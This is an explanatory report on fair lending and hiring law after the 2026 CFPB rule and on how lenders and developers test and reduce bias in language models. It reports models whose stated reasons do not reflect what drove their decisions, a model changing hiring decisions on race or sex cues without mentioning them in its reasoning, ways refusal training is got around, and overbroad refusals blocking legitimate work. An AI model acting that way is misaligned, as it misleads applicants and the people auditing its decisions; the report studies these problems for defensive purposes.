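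The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule. The objection that is hardest for it to answer concerns section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. That section forbids discrimination "because of race" and doesn't mention consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation and relied on an older case about a differently worded statute. That is true, but lower courts must still follow the holding.

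Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report that names *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides to applying the Act. Supporters of the rule answer that Congress had already written the key words in 1974. But Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, so the report is better evidence than supporters acknowledge. Opponents have a weaker objection based on punitive damages. Under the Act, courts setting these damages should consider whether a violation was intentional. Opponents correctly infer that some violations are unintentional, but these could be violations such as forgetting to send a required notice, which has nothing to do with disparate impact.

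On 27 May 2026, two nonprofits and two consultancies challenged the rule in the federal court in Washington, DC. They argue that it is arbitrary, contrary to the statute and procedurally defective, and that the acting director's appointment makes it invalid anyway (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The consultancies are BLDS, which provides statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI, a software company (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). Both presumably stand to lose business if lenders stop testing. On 29 October, with the rule still in force, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit in the federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*,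 2026).

Courts can still decide for themselves whether the Act covers disparate impact, because they no longer have to defer to the bureau. Only the Ninth Circuit has squarely held that it does, though other appeals courts have assumed so. But the Act gives a defence to any lender that follows an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down.

The CFPB's final rule changes little for mortgage lenders because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) points out that the rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some business lending. The finance company in the Colorado and Texas example makes personal loans, so its impact ratio of 0.70 now creates more risk under state law than under federal law.

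### Earnest and the state attorneys general

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced that the student lender Earnest Operations would pay $2.5 million to settle the state's allegations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

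The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office makes four main allegations against Earnest. Until September 2017, the company's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Applicants lost points for other people's defaults, and Black and Hispanic applicants were penalised more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card. It gave some rejected applicants inaccurate or vague reasons, and it never tested its models for disparate impact.

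Earnest's staff chose the variables and weights in its refinancing model by judgement, and until 2018 its underwriters could override the model's results with no written policy on exceptions. The state alleges that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans partly to reproduce those earlier decisions. A lender that fine-tunes a language model on its loan officers' past decisions would be doing much the same thing.

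Earnest had to stop using the default rate and school rank. It must test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of each model's training algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, the price offered and whether the borrower repaid. It must also keep records of its automated decisions for four years.

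The assurance sets no minimum impact ratio and does not expressly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives. It binds only Earnest. Its legal basis is less secure than it was, because part of the state's argument was that any violation of the federal credit statute also violated the state's consumer protection law. But the state also alleged that deploying the models without reasonable safeguards was unfair in itself, which doesn't depend on Regulation B.

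### How lenders test a credit model

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about what lenders do in practice. They did not interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and the interviews predate the 2026 rule. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. Most described roughly the same sequence of work, though no two lenders seem to do it in exactly the same way.

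The team first rates each model's risk. Models that approve loans or set prices usually get the full analysis, and models that affect customers less directly get less.

Then it estimates who the applicants are, because outside mortgage lending the lender generally has no record of their race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the applicant's surname with their neighbourhood:

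P(race | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(neighbourhood | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one. The lender can give the applicant a weight of two thirds among Black applicants and one third among white applicants.

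These estimates can be wrong in a consistent direction. The method will tend to count a Black applicant in a mostly white suburb as white. If such applicants have higher incomes and get more loans, the lender's figures will exaggerate the gap between the groups.

Once it has these estimates, the team measures the disparity. It might calculate the impact ratio, the gap in average scores relative to their spread, or the difference in the probability of approval. One lawyer's institution instead compares the model's predicted default rates for Black and white borrowers with the historical rates, and treats the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap. This comparison addresses whether the disparity is justified. Even if the predictions match history, another model might have a smaller gap, and the historical rates may include borrowers who defaulted because an earlier lender charged them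 too much.

The team also reviews the model's variables. Some lenders sort them into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear connection to creditworthiness. Reviewers ask whether a variable makes sense as a predictor of repayment and whether it correlates so closely with race that it acts as a substitute for it. The default rate of an applicant's college would be a good candidate for the red list.

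If the disparity is large enough, the team looks for a less discriminatory model. Most interviewees described a method called drop-one, in which the lender removes one variable, retrains the model, checks the result, and repeats this for each other variable. A few described training thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best. Several engineers thought drop-one no longer worked for complex models, which can often reconstruct a missing variable from the rest.

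The teams argue most about how much performance to give up. Lenders often measure performance with the KS statistic. For any cut-off score, one can compare the share of defaulters who fall below it with the share of reliable borrowers who do, and KS is the largest gap between the two. If the gap is widest where 70% of defaulters and 20% of reliable borrowers fall below the cut-off, KS is 0.50. One vendor described modellers who refused an alternative model with a KS of 0.49 because the original scored 0.50. It also pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% with age before they retrain it. A lender that accepts such a loss for convenience can't easily claim that a smaller loss is unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity.

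Finally, the team writes a memo covering the model's variables, its performance, the test results and any alternatives the lender rejected. Executives decide whether to accept the team's advice. Black and colleagues found some lenders who want to show an examiner that they searched for alternatives and others who want to find something better, and one engineer saw a big difference between the two groups.

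After launch, the lender has to repeat the tests, since its applicants change even if the model doesn't. The Earnest assurance gives a reasonable schedule of a yearly test and another after any material change.

### What lenders leave untested

The interviews suggest large gaps in lenders' testing. Lenders mostly test for race and sex, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers religion, national origin, marital status, age and income from public assistance. One engineer said firms had little interest in working out how to test for more because regulators seemed satisfied. Data are also scarce. For example, surnames and addresses reveal very little about marital status.

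Some lenders also don't test models that use ordinary credit data. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often saw no value in statistically testing such models, even some that used AI techniques, partly because it wouldn't know what to change afterwards. That reasoning is circular, because a lender has to run tests to learn which changes would help.

Fair lending law mostly covers institutions that lend. The rules for a bank do not apply to a company that sells it credit scores, or presumably to one that sells it access to a language model.

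Lenders kept these programmes going mainly because of examiners, not the threat of a lawsuit. Interviewees worried most about examiners, who visit lenders routinely and can ask to see the tests even if no one has complained. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The CFPB had stopped bias reviews that relied only on statistics even before it changed the rule, so pressure from federal examiners has largely gone. Mortgage lenders and lenders in strict states will probably keep their programmes. Several industry commenters who supported the new rule still asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race, because other laws might require it.

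### A language model in underwriting

The finance company could estimate its applicants' race and measure its approval rates as before, because it has their names and addresses and knows whom it approved. It would only have to decide how to count the chatbot's "refer" answers, and the most sensible way would be to use what the loan officer did next.

Reviewing the variables is much harder for the chatbot than for a scorecard. A scorecard might have 20 inputs, and a reviewer can read the list. The chatbot reads an application, months of bank statements and a covering letter, and nobody can list what it picks up from them. Payments to a particular church or grocery shop could suggest an applicant's religion or national origin. A list of approved variables is little use if any line of a bank statement can influence the answer.

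However, the company can control the information the chatbot receives. It can remove names and addresses, leave out the covering letter, or replace the bank statements with totals for income, rent and missed payments. It can then rerun the same applications and see how approvals change. This version of drop-one is quicker than the original because it needs no retraining.

A mortgage experiment shows why the company should also test for a direct response to race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real loan applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score, and asked commercial language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher rates, than white applicants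 with identical finances. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant for the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher for the same rate. The gaps were largest for applicants with low scores.

Bowen and colleagues then told the models to make unbiased decisions. The approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank significantly. A lender should add such an instruction, which takes a minute, but it also has to check that the instruction works on its own model. The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't assume the 120-point figure applies to current ones. Like any name-swap test, the experiment also could not detect a disparity that arises through income, rent or choice of college.

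### Customer complaints

Lenders may adopt language models sooner for customer service than for lending decisions, and Regulation B also covers how they service and collect loans. A lender could easily rate a complaints tool as lower risk than a credit model, even though the tool can determine who gets money back.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether such a tool responds to the way people write. Priest told two language models to rewrite real complaints from the CFPB's public database in 36 styles and to keep every fact. The styles combined two ages, two levels of education, three levels of socioeconomic status, and urban, suburban or rural residence. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini and a third system, Jev, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Jev gives a probability for each remedy. The main test used 72,000 rewritten versions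 of 1,000 complaints that Priest had not used to develop the hypotheses.

Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly better remedies. The largest gap in payments on the main test was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high school styles with GPT-4o-mini, which gives an impact ratio of 0.947. Changing the facts of a complaint had at least 49 times as much effect as changing its style.

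The decisions were less stable for individuals than the group averages suggest. When the same complaint was written in two different styles, GPT-5-mini reached different decisions about payment 6.3% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 3.8%. For nearly 23% of complaints, GPT-5-mini's payment decision varied across the 36 styles. Most of this variation had little to do with age or class. In an analysis of Jev, persona effects that held up across both rewriting models explained only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. About 47% came from which model had rewritten the complaint, and another 39% came mostly from the chance wording of the particular rewrite.

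Disparate impact law addresses differences in outcomes between groups. It doesn't forbid a lender to be inconsistent if it is equally inconsistent with every group. But a lender that tests each complaint only once could mistake random variation for bias, or miss a small bias hidden by that variation, so it needs to test several rewrites of each complaint.

Priest also tested a fix that a lender could adopt, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote 500 of the complaints, in all their versions, into one plain, polite style before deciding. This cut its education gap on the three-step scale of remedies by 94% and its status gap by 87%, and left it about as sensitive to the facts. But the same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that younger and less educated styles did better, and it did not make either system's individual decisions detectably more stable. A lender therefore can't assume that a fix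 for one model will work on another.

These results may understate the problem in real use, because people with less education may leave out a date or an account number, and the rewrites were supposed to keep all such details. One outside model judged that 3.3% of a sample of rewrites had changed a fact that could matter, and another judged that 11.7% had, but the unstable decisions persisted when Priest excluded the flagged versions. The study did not test styles associated with race, and the Act protects only age among the four traits it did test, so a lender would still have to compare remedies across estimated racial groups in its own records.

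### Marketing

The 2026 rule also reduced the federal risk of using a model to write a lender's advertisements or choose which customers receive an offer. Regulation B used to forbid statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected trait. It now covers statements of intent to discriminate, and the CFPB specifies that encouraging one group is not unlawful discouragement of everyone else. A model that writes warmer letters to a wealthy white suburb than to a Black neighbourhood probably wouldn't violate the new rule.

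Mortgage advertising still comes under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws may be stricter. A lender can test its targeting by estimating the race of everyone it could have contacted and comparing the share of each group that received the offer. Wording is harder to test, but a lender can randomly send two versions to similar customers and compare who responds to each.

If the model talks to customers and steers some towards a cheap loan and others towards an expensive one, the lender should treat it as a pricing model. A team that classifies the model as a marketing tool may never count how many customers it steers towards each loan, even though this is easy to do.

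### Reasons for refusing credit

A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific, principal reasons. The 2026 rule leaves this duty in place, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page still lists adverse action notices among the subjects Regulation B covers. An accurate reason lets applicants correct an error or improve their chances next time. It can also reveal that the lender relied on a questionable variable.

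Earnest allegedly failed to give applicants specific, accurate reasons for denials, even with simple models. Staff picked reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, left out some of the educational variables the models used. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to give a specific one, and an employee then had to work out the reason without being able to see how the lending model had produced the result.

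A language model creates the opposite problem, since it nearly always gives a specific reason. Suppose the finance company's chatbot recommends "decline" and explains that the applicant's income is too low. The chatbot generates that explanation because it is plausible for this application, and it may not describe what determined the recommendation. Asking for the reasons before the recommendation doesn't solve this, because a factor the chatbot never mentions can still affect both.

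In a small example from Priest, GPT-4o-mini labelled 92% of the rewritten complaints as written by college graduates when asked about the writers' education, yet its decisions favoured the versions in a college-educated style. The model's explanations of those decisions would be unlikely to mention a difference that it barely distinguished when asked directly.

The company can check a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. For example, it could double the applicant's income and run the application again. If the chatbot still recommends "decline", low income was probably not the main reason, or at least not the only one. If removing the covering letter changes the answer to "approve", the notice about income was misleading. Because the chatbot's answers vary, the company would have to repeat each test several times, which becomes expensive across thousands of refusals. The tests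 might also rule out the stated reason without finding the real one.

A better design would use the language model only to extract income, rent and missed payments from the documents, and an ordinary scorecard to make the decision from those figures. The reasons would then come from the scorecard, and staff could check the extracted figures against the bank statements. Earnest has to use interpretable models for underwriting and be able to validate every reason on every notice, and it is hard to see how a chatbot that makes the recommendation itself could meet that standard. The company would lose whatever information the chatbot drew from the covering letters, but the company would also find that information the hardest to justify using.

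### Where the lender needs the developer

| Step | What the lender can do alone | What it needs from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate group membership | All of it | Nothing |
| Measure disparities | All of it, from its own decisions | Nothing |
| Review variables | Restrict the inputs and test the effect of removing each one | Information about the training data |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | Compare prompts, inputs, cut-offs and rival models | Alternative versions, or retraining |
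| Document | Record prompts, settings, outputs and decisions | The model's exact version, and how the developer trained it |
| Monitor | Repeat the tests each year | Notice of changes, and continued access to old versions |
| Give reasons | Let a scorecard decide, or test stated reasons | Tools that trace what influenced an answer, if reliable ones exist |

The lender can do most of this work because most of it concerns the lender's own applicants and decisions.

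A lender using a general-purpose language model would have trouble keeping the inventory that Earnest agreed to keep, which must include each model's parameters and training data. A lender that pays to use a model on the developer's servers normally has neither. If it downloads an open-weight model, it has the parameters but usually not the training data. And if a developer changes a hosted model without notice, the lender's earlier test results may not apply to the new version.

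Since fair lending law rarely applies to the developer, the lender has to secure the developer's help through its contract. A large bank could insist on fixed versions, advance notice of changes and a summary of the training data before it signs. The finance company, which built its screener on an ordinary account whose terms forbid lending decisions, is in no position to ask for these terms.

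## What could a developer change in training, and what would each change achieve?

A developer can make a language model much less sensitive to names and other signs of race or sex, but it can't train a general-purpose model to give every employer a good impact ratio, because the ratio also depends on each employer's applicants, prompt and cut-off. Most training methods researchers have tested therefore guard against disparate treatment and affect disparate impact only indirectly.

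### Four possible targets

The developer has to choose a goal for training. It could teach the model to ignore group cues, so that an application gets the same answer whatever the applicant's name. It could train the model to judge Black and white applicants with equal accuracy, or to select the same share of applicants from each group. Or it could train the model to refuse to make consequential decisions at all.

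Each training target serves a different legal purpose. Ignoring group cues guards against disparate treatment. Equal selection rates would leave a disparate impact plaintiff with no disparity to show. Equal accuracy supports a business necessity defense, because an employer would struggle to defend a score that predicts performance for one group but not another. Refusing hiring and lending tasks keeps the developer out of those decisions, which reduces its exposure to the agency theory in *Mobley*.

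A model can ignore names and have equal error rates across groups but still select the groups at different rates. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply to the hotel chain, and 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants are suitable, perhaps because fewer Black applicants have had the chance to work in hotels. The model ignores names, and in each group it picks 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable ones. It is right about 80 people in each group, but it selects 56 white applicants and 44 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.79. To bring both selection rates to 50%, the chain would have to drop six white applicants and add six Black applicants, and the error rates would then differ between the groups.

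In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) add a fairness constraint to the training of the reward model. Developers often use a reward model during post-training to score the main model's answers, so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. The constraint takes one of three forms, which roughly correspond to equal selection rates, equal error rates and ignoring group cues. Choi and colleagues report less bias with no loss of quality on several language models, though they prove that accuracy and fairness trade off against each other. Someone still has to choose the constraint, and the right choice may differ between a hiring tool and a medical one.

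### Why fairness definitions don't carry over

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no training method could make a general-purpose model fair in the sense researchers use for narrower systems.

A lender can remove applicants' sex from a scorecard's data by deleting one column, but the developer of a language model would have to remove such information from ordinary text, where it appears throughout. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

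Equal selection rates and equal error rates have to be defined for a particular population, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population that people might use it on. Different uses also need different information. A lender shouldn't consider an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. Removing every trait that is sensitive in some use would leave the model with little information for any use.

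A system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. A vendor might have one model summarise résumés and another rank the summaries. Each model could pass its own fairness test, and the two together could still disadvantage a group.

These are good reasons for a legislature not to make developers certify that a model has no disparate impact, but developers should still improve models for uses that are already common. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically or measure how closely a real model could satisfy these definitions. Title VII doesn't require fairness in every context either, since a court considers one employer's practice at a time.

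### When recognising a difference is correct

Training a model to ignore group membership everywhere would also make some of its answers wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The shop can refuse to let a job candidate wear a baseball cap, but it may have to allow a hijab, because Title VII requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. A hiring assistant that treated the two alike would give the shop bad legal advice.

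Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets, on subjects such as law, asylum and the make-up of occupations. Half of the questions in each set call for a distinction between groups and half don't. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where none was called for)

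If a model draws the correct distinction in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for one, its difference awareness is 0.6. If it also draws a distinction in 200 of another 1,000 questions that don't call for one, its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75.

Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and a version of Gemma 2 scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Developers who rely on the popular benchmarks have little reason to notice these weaknesses, since a model that never distinguishes between groups could do well on 32 of the 37 benchmarks the researchers reviewed.

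Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but said that neither sex was after being told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't. A sensible target for a hiring assistant is therefore to ignore the applicant's religion when it scores the application, without ignoring group differences in general. It should still know what the law requires if the manager asks about head coverings.

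### Filtering and rebalancing training data

A developer can filter abusive or stereotyped text out of the pre-training data, or add text about groups that rarely appear in it. Both change the associations the model can learn.

Filtering harmful text out of training data can harm the people it is meant to help. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested filtering strategies from 55 technical reports on language models. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups even less represented in the data. One likely reason is that a filter can't easily distinguish abuse from a discussion of abuse. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that toxicity filters may also remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. A model trained on less text in a dialect might then misjudge a covering letter written in it.

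Developers also can't easily tell which mixture of data works best. To test this properly, they would have to retrain the model on each candidate mixture, which is often infeasible, so they rely on rules of thumb and small experiments. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, conclude that researchers don't yet know enough about how training data affect fairness in later uses to prescribe a dataset.

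Even a filter that removed all abusive text from the training data would leave in the accurate facts that drive many disparities. The model would still learn that hotel managers often have degrees, and it might still prefer applicants with degrees. A developer may have other good reasons to filter abuse, but it can't honestly promise an employer a better impact ratio as a result.

### Fine-tuning on matched pairs

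A more direct method is to write two versions of a prompt that differ only in a group cue and train the model to treat them alike. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this during reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each answer and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The method adjusts the rewards so that both versions of a prompt have the same expected reward.

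The researchers built about 2,500 matched pairs from four public collections of text. They labelled each pair by whether group information should affect a correct answer, using a policy they had developed with experts in the relevant fields. The developer equalises rewards only where group information shouldn't matter, so this training could leave the answer about the hijab unchanged. The method made models more consistent on several tests and preserved the quality of their answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for following instructions, had perpetuated their bias.

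Training on matched pairs teaches a model to ignore the cues that differ within each pair. It does not address an employer's rule against gaps in work history. A developer could write pairs that differ in work history instead, but only the employer knows whether a gap matters for the job. The pairs also need to resemble real use. If they contain only a short description of a candidate, the effect may disappear when a recruiter adds three pages about the company.

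### Preference training and written principles

In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers, and the developer trains the model to favour the better one. The developer can guide the comparison with written principles, such as a rule against considering race in decisions about people. Such principles might influence the model's behaviour in situations for which nobody has written a matched pair. The size of this effect may depend on the training method. *BiasGRPO* (2026) argues that training on a fixed set of comparisons generalises less well than training in which the model keeps producing new answers for the developer to score.

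Post-training can also introduce bias that the pre-trained model hardly had. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, gave 29 models fictional candidates for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. On average, the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. If these effects simply combine, as the study's tests suggest, white men would advance at about 0.82 times the rate of equally qualified Black women.

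To isolate the cause, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten pre-trained models with the same models after post-training. The advantage for women grew by 396% and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the effects in the pre-trained models were tiny. The pre-trained models also hardly responded to qualifications, so an employer that used one to avoid bias would be choosing people almost at random.

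The researchers trace the disability penalty to the post-training data. Olmo 3 is the only model family in the study whose training data are fully public. In its safety data, 4.6% of the examples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argue for disabled people's equal standing are 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding examples about disability and retraining the model to see whether the penalty shrank. A developer could run that experiment with fairly little compute, because only the post-training would need to be repeated.

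As far as the study shows, none of these developers had aimed post-training at hiring, so the results are a warning about side effects, not evidence that carefully written principles would fail. A developer that writes a principle about race and sex should also check for bias about age and disability afterwards. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studies a related risk, that preference training aimed only at gender changes bias about other traits.

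The comparison with people is more favorable. In earlier field experiments, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than applicants without disabilities. An employer could cite these figures if a plaintiff proposed human recruiters as the less discriminatory alternative.

### Instructions in the prompt

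Instructions are the easiest method to apply, and a deployer can add them without the developer's help. They don't change the model's parameters, so their effect depends on how well the model can already follow them.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's model Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, from job offers and loans to parole. They described each person in a paragraph, varied the age, sex and race, and recorded the probability that the model would answer "yes". Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60.

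The researchers then added instructions, such as a statement that discrimination was illegal or a request to decide as if the personal details had been removed. The two best instructions cut the average bias score, measured on a logarithmic scale, to about 0.15. A score of 0.15 means that if a 60-year-old white man had a 50% chance of a "yes", someone in a favoured group would have about a 54% chance. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the originals, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

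Tamkin and colleagues noted that real users might supply longer documents, such as résumés, which could change the results. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real information technology résumés with the names changed, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. With little other context, the models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at nearly equal rates. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page.

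The gap returned even though the anti-bias instructions were still in the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé when the prompt included a description of Meta. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. An 11-point gap can fail the four-fifths rule, since rates of 50% and 39% give a ratio of 0.78. Women were also selected more often than men, by a smaller margin. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so a gap that favors Black or female applicants is still a legal risk.

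The researchers could not predict when the bias would appear. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the bias, but it came back when the instructions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed, without mentioning either trait in its written reasoning, so an employer checking these explanations for bias would have found nothing wrong.

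Newer models seem less biased in simple tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex.

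Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the pre-training data and then became more precise. Their results for OpenAI's models fit that account, but they did not examine how any company trained its models. They also used a short, fixed prompt that didn't describe the company's culture, ask for only the top 10% of candidates or include an anti-bias instruction. Karvonen and Marks's models looked fair under similar conditions, so we can't tell from this study whether GPT-5.4-mini would stay neutral with a realistic prompt. An employer can test this by running its own prompt with and without the company description.

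A developer that tests only hiring decisions can miss differences in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but recommended lower pay for them.

### Editing internal representations

With an internal edit, a developer tries to remove information about a candidate while the model is running, rather than instructing the model not to use it. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction among them that corresponds to a concept. Karvonen and Marks used the difference between the average activations for text about Black people and for text about white people, after some rescaling, as the race direction. They found a gender direction in the same way.

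The edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups. For one direction, the formula is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, v′ is the edited one, u is the unit-length direction, v·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If text about white candidates averages 6 along the race direction and text about Black candidates averages 2, the edit sets every activation's position to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

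This edit worked much better than instructions. On four open models, the gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the company descriptions. The edit carried over to real résumés, even though the researchers had found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short invented scenarios, which looked quite different. It also reduced bias when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse, which deleting names would not have done.

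The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero, damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

An edit of this kind partly answers Anthis and colleagues' objection that removing information for one use makes the model worse for another, because a developer could switch the edit on for hiring and off for medical questions. But someone has to tell the uses apart, and only a company with access to the model's internals can apply the edit. An employer using a model on the developer's servers can't apply it unless the developer offers it as an option.

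The information may also survive in another form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several edits meant to switch the gender represented in Llama 2, an older model. After the most thorough edit, a new classifier could still recover the original gender 63.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. That edit also reduced a classifier's accuracy in identifying professions by 6.7 points. The simpler edits made gender easier to recover. These results don't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who neutralised traits rather than switching them and who measured decisions. But they do mean that a developer shouldn't describe an edited model as unaware of gender.

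Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. They did not test age, although the age discrimination claim against Workday has advanced further than the other claims, and Claude 2.0 showed a bias against older people. Their edit also would not stop a model from applying an unnecessary degree requirement.

### Refusing consequential decisions

A developer can train a model to decline requests to choose whom to hire or lend to, or add a filter that blocks such requests before they reach the model. If either works, the model produces no decisions, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio for it.

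A ban in the terms of use doesn't produce this behaviour by itself. Anthropic did not permit the high-risk uses that Tamkin and colleagues studied, yet Claude 2.0 almost always answered their prompts with "yes" or "no". The models in Gao and colleagues' study also screened candidates when asked.

Refusal training would be easy to get around. If the model refuses to rank candidates, a recruiter can ask for a summary of each candidate's strengths, or a score for "experience with booking systems", and then rank them in a spreadsheet. If the developer blocks those requests too, it also blocks a candidate who wants feedback on a résumé and a small employer who wants help writing fair interview questions. A company that downloads an open model can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it.

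Blocking whole subjects has similar drawbacks. Raman and colleagues mention property deeds with clauses that once barred people of certain races from owning or occupying homes. Lawyers can use a language model to find these clauses, but a model that won't produce or discuss racist language may be useless for the task.

A narrow refusal makes more sense. A model could decline to give a final "reject" on a loan or job application unless the developer has approved the customer for that use. This would stop careless uses and give the developer evidence that it takes its own terms seriously, but it would not stop a determined customer.

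### What a developer can do without retraining

A developer can give its customers better evidence without changing the model. Raman and colleagues argue that the law should require such evidence, because nobody can set a threshold such as four-fifths for a model without knowing its use. They want model providers to study how their training choices affect bias, and to disclose which businesses use their models and for what. They want deployers to disclose how they use the models and to test them on the people affected.

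An evaluation for hiring should use the conditions that have exposed bias before, including real job descriptions, text about the employer and an instruction to choose only the strongest few candidates. It should test for bias by age and disability as well as race and sex, and in pay as well as selection. Red-teaming needs similar variety. Zollo and colleagues recommend combining several sets of hostile questions and publishing the code and prompts so that others can repeat the test.

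Models' scores vary from one run to the next, so the test described in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) scores the original CVs several times to measure this variation before attributing any difference to race or sex. It then changes a group cue on one CV, scores it again and puts it back among the others. This shows whether the change would have moved the person up or down the ranking, which is more useful to an employer than a difference in average scores.

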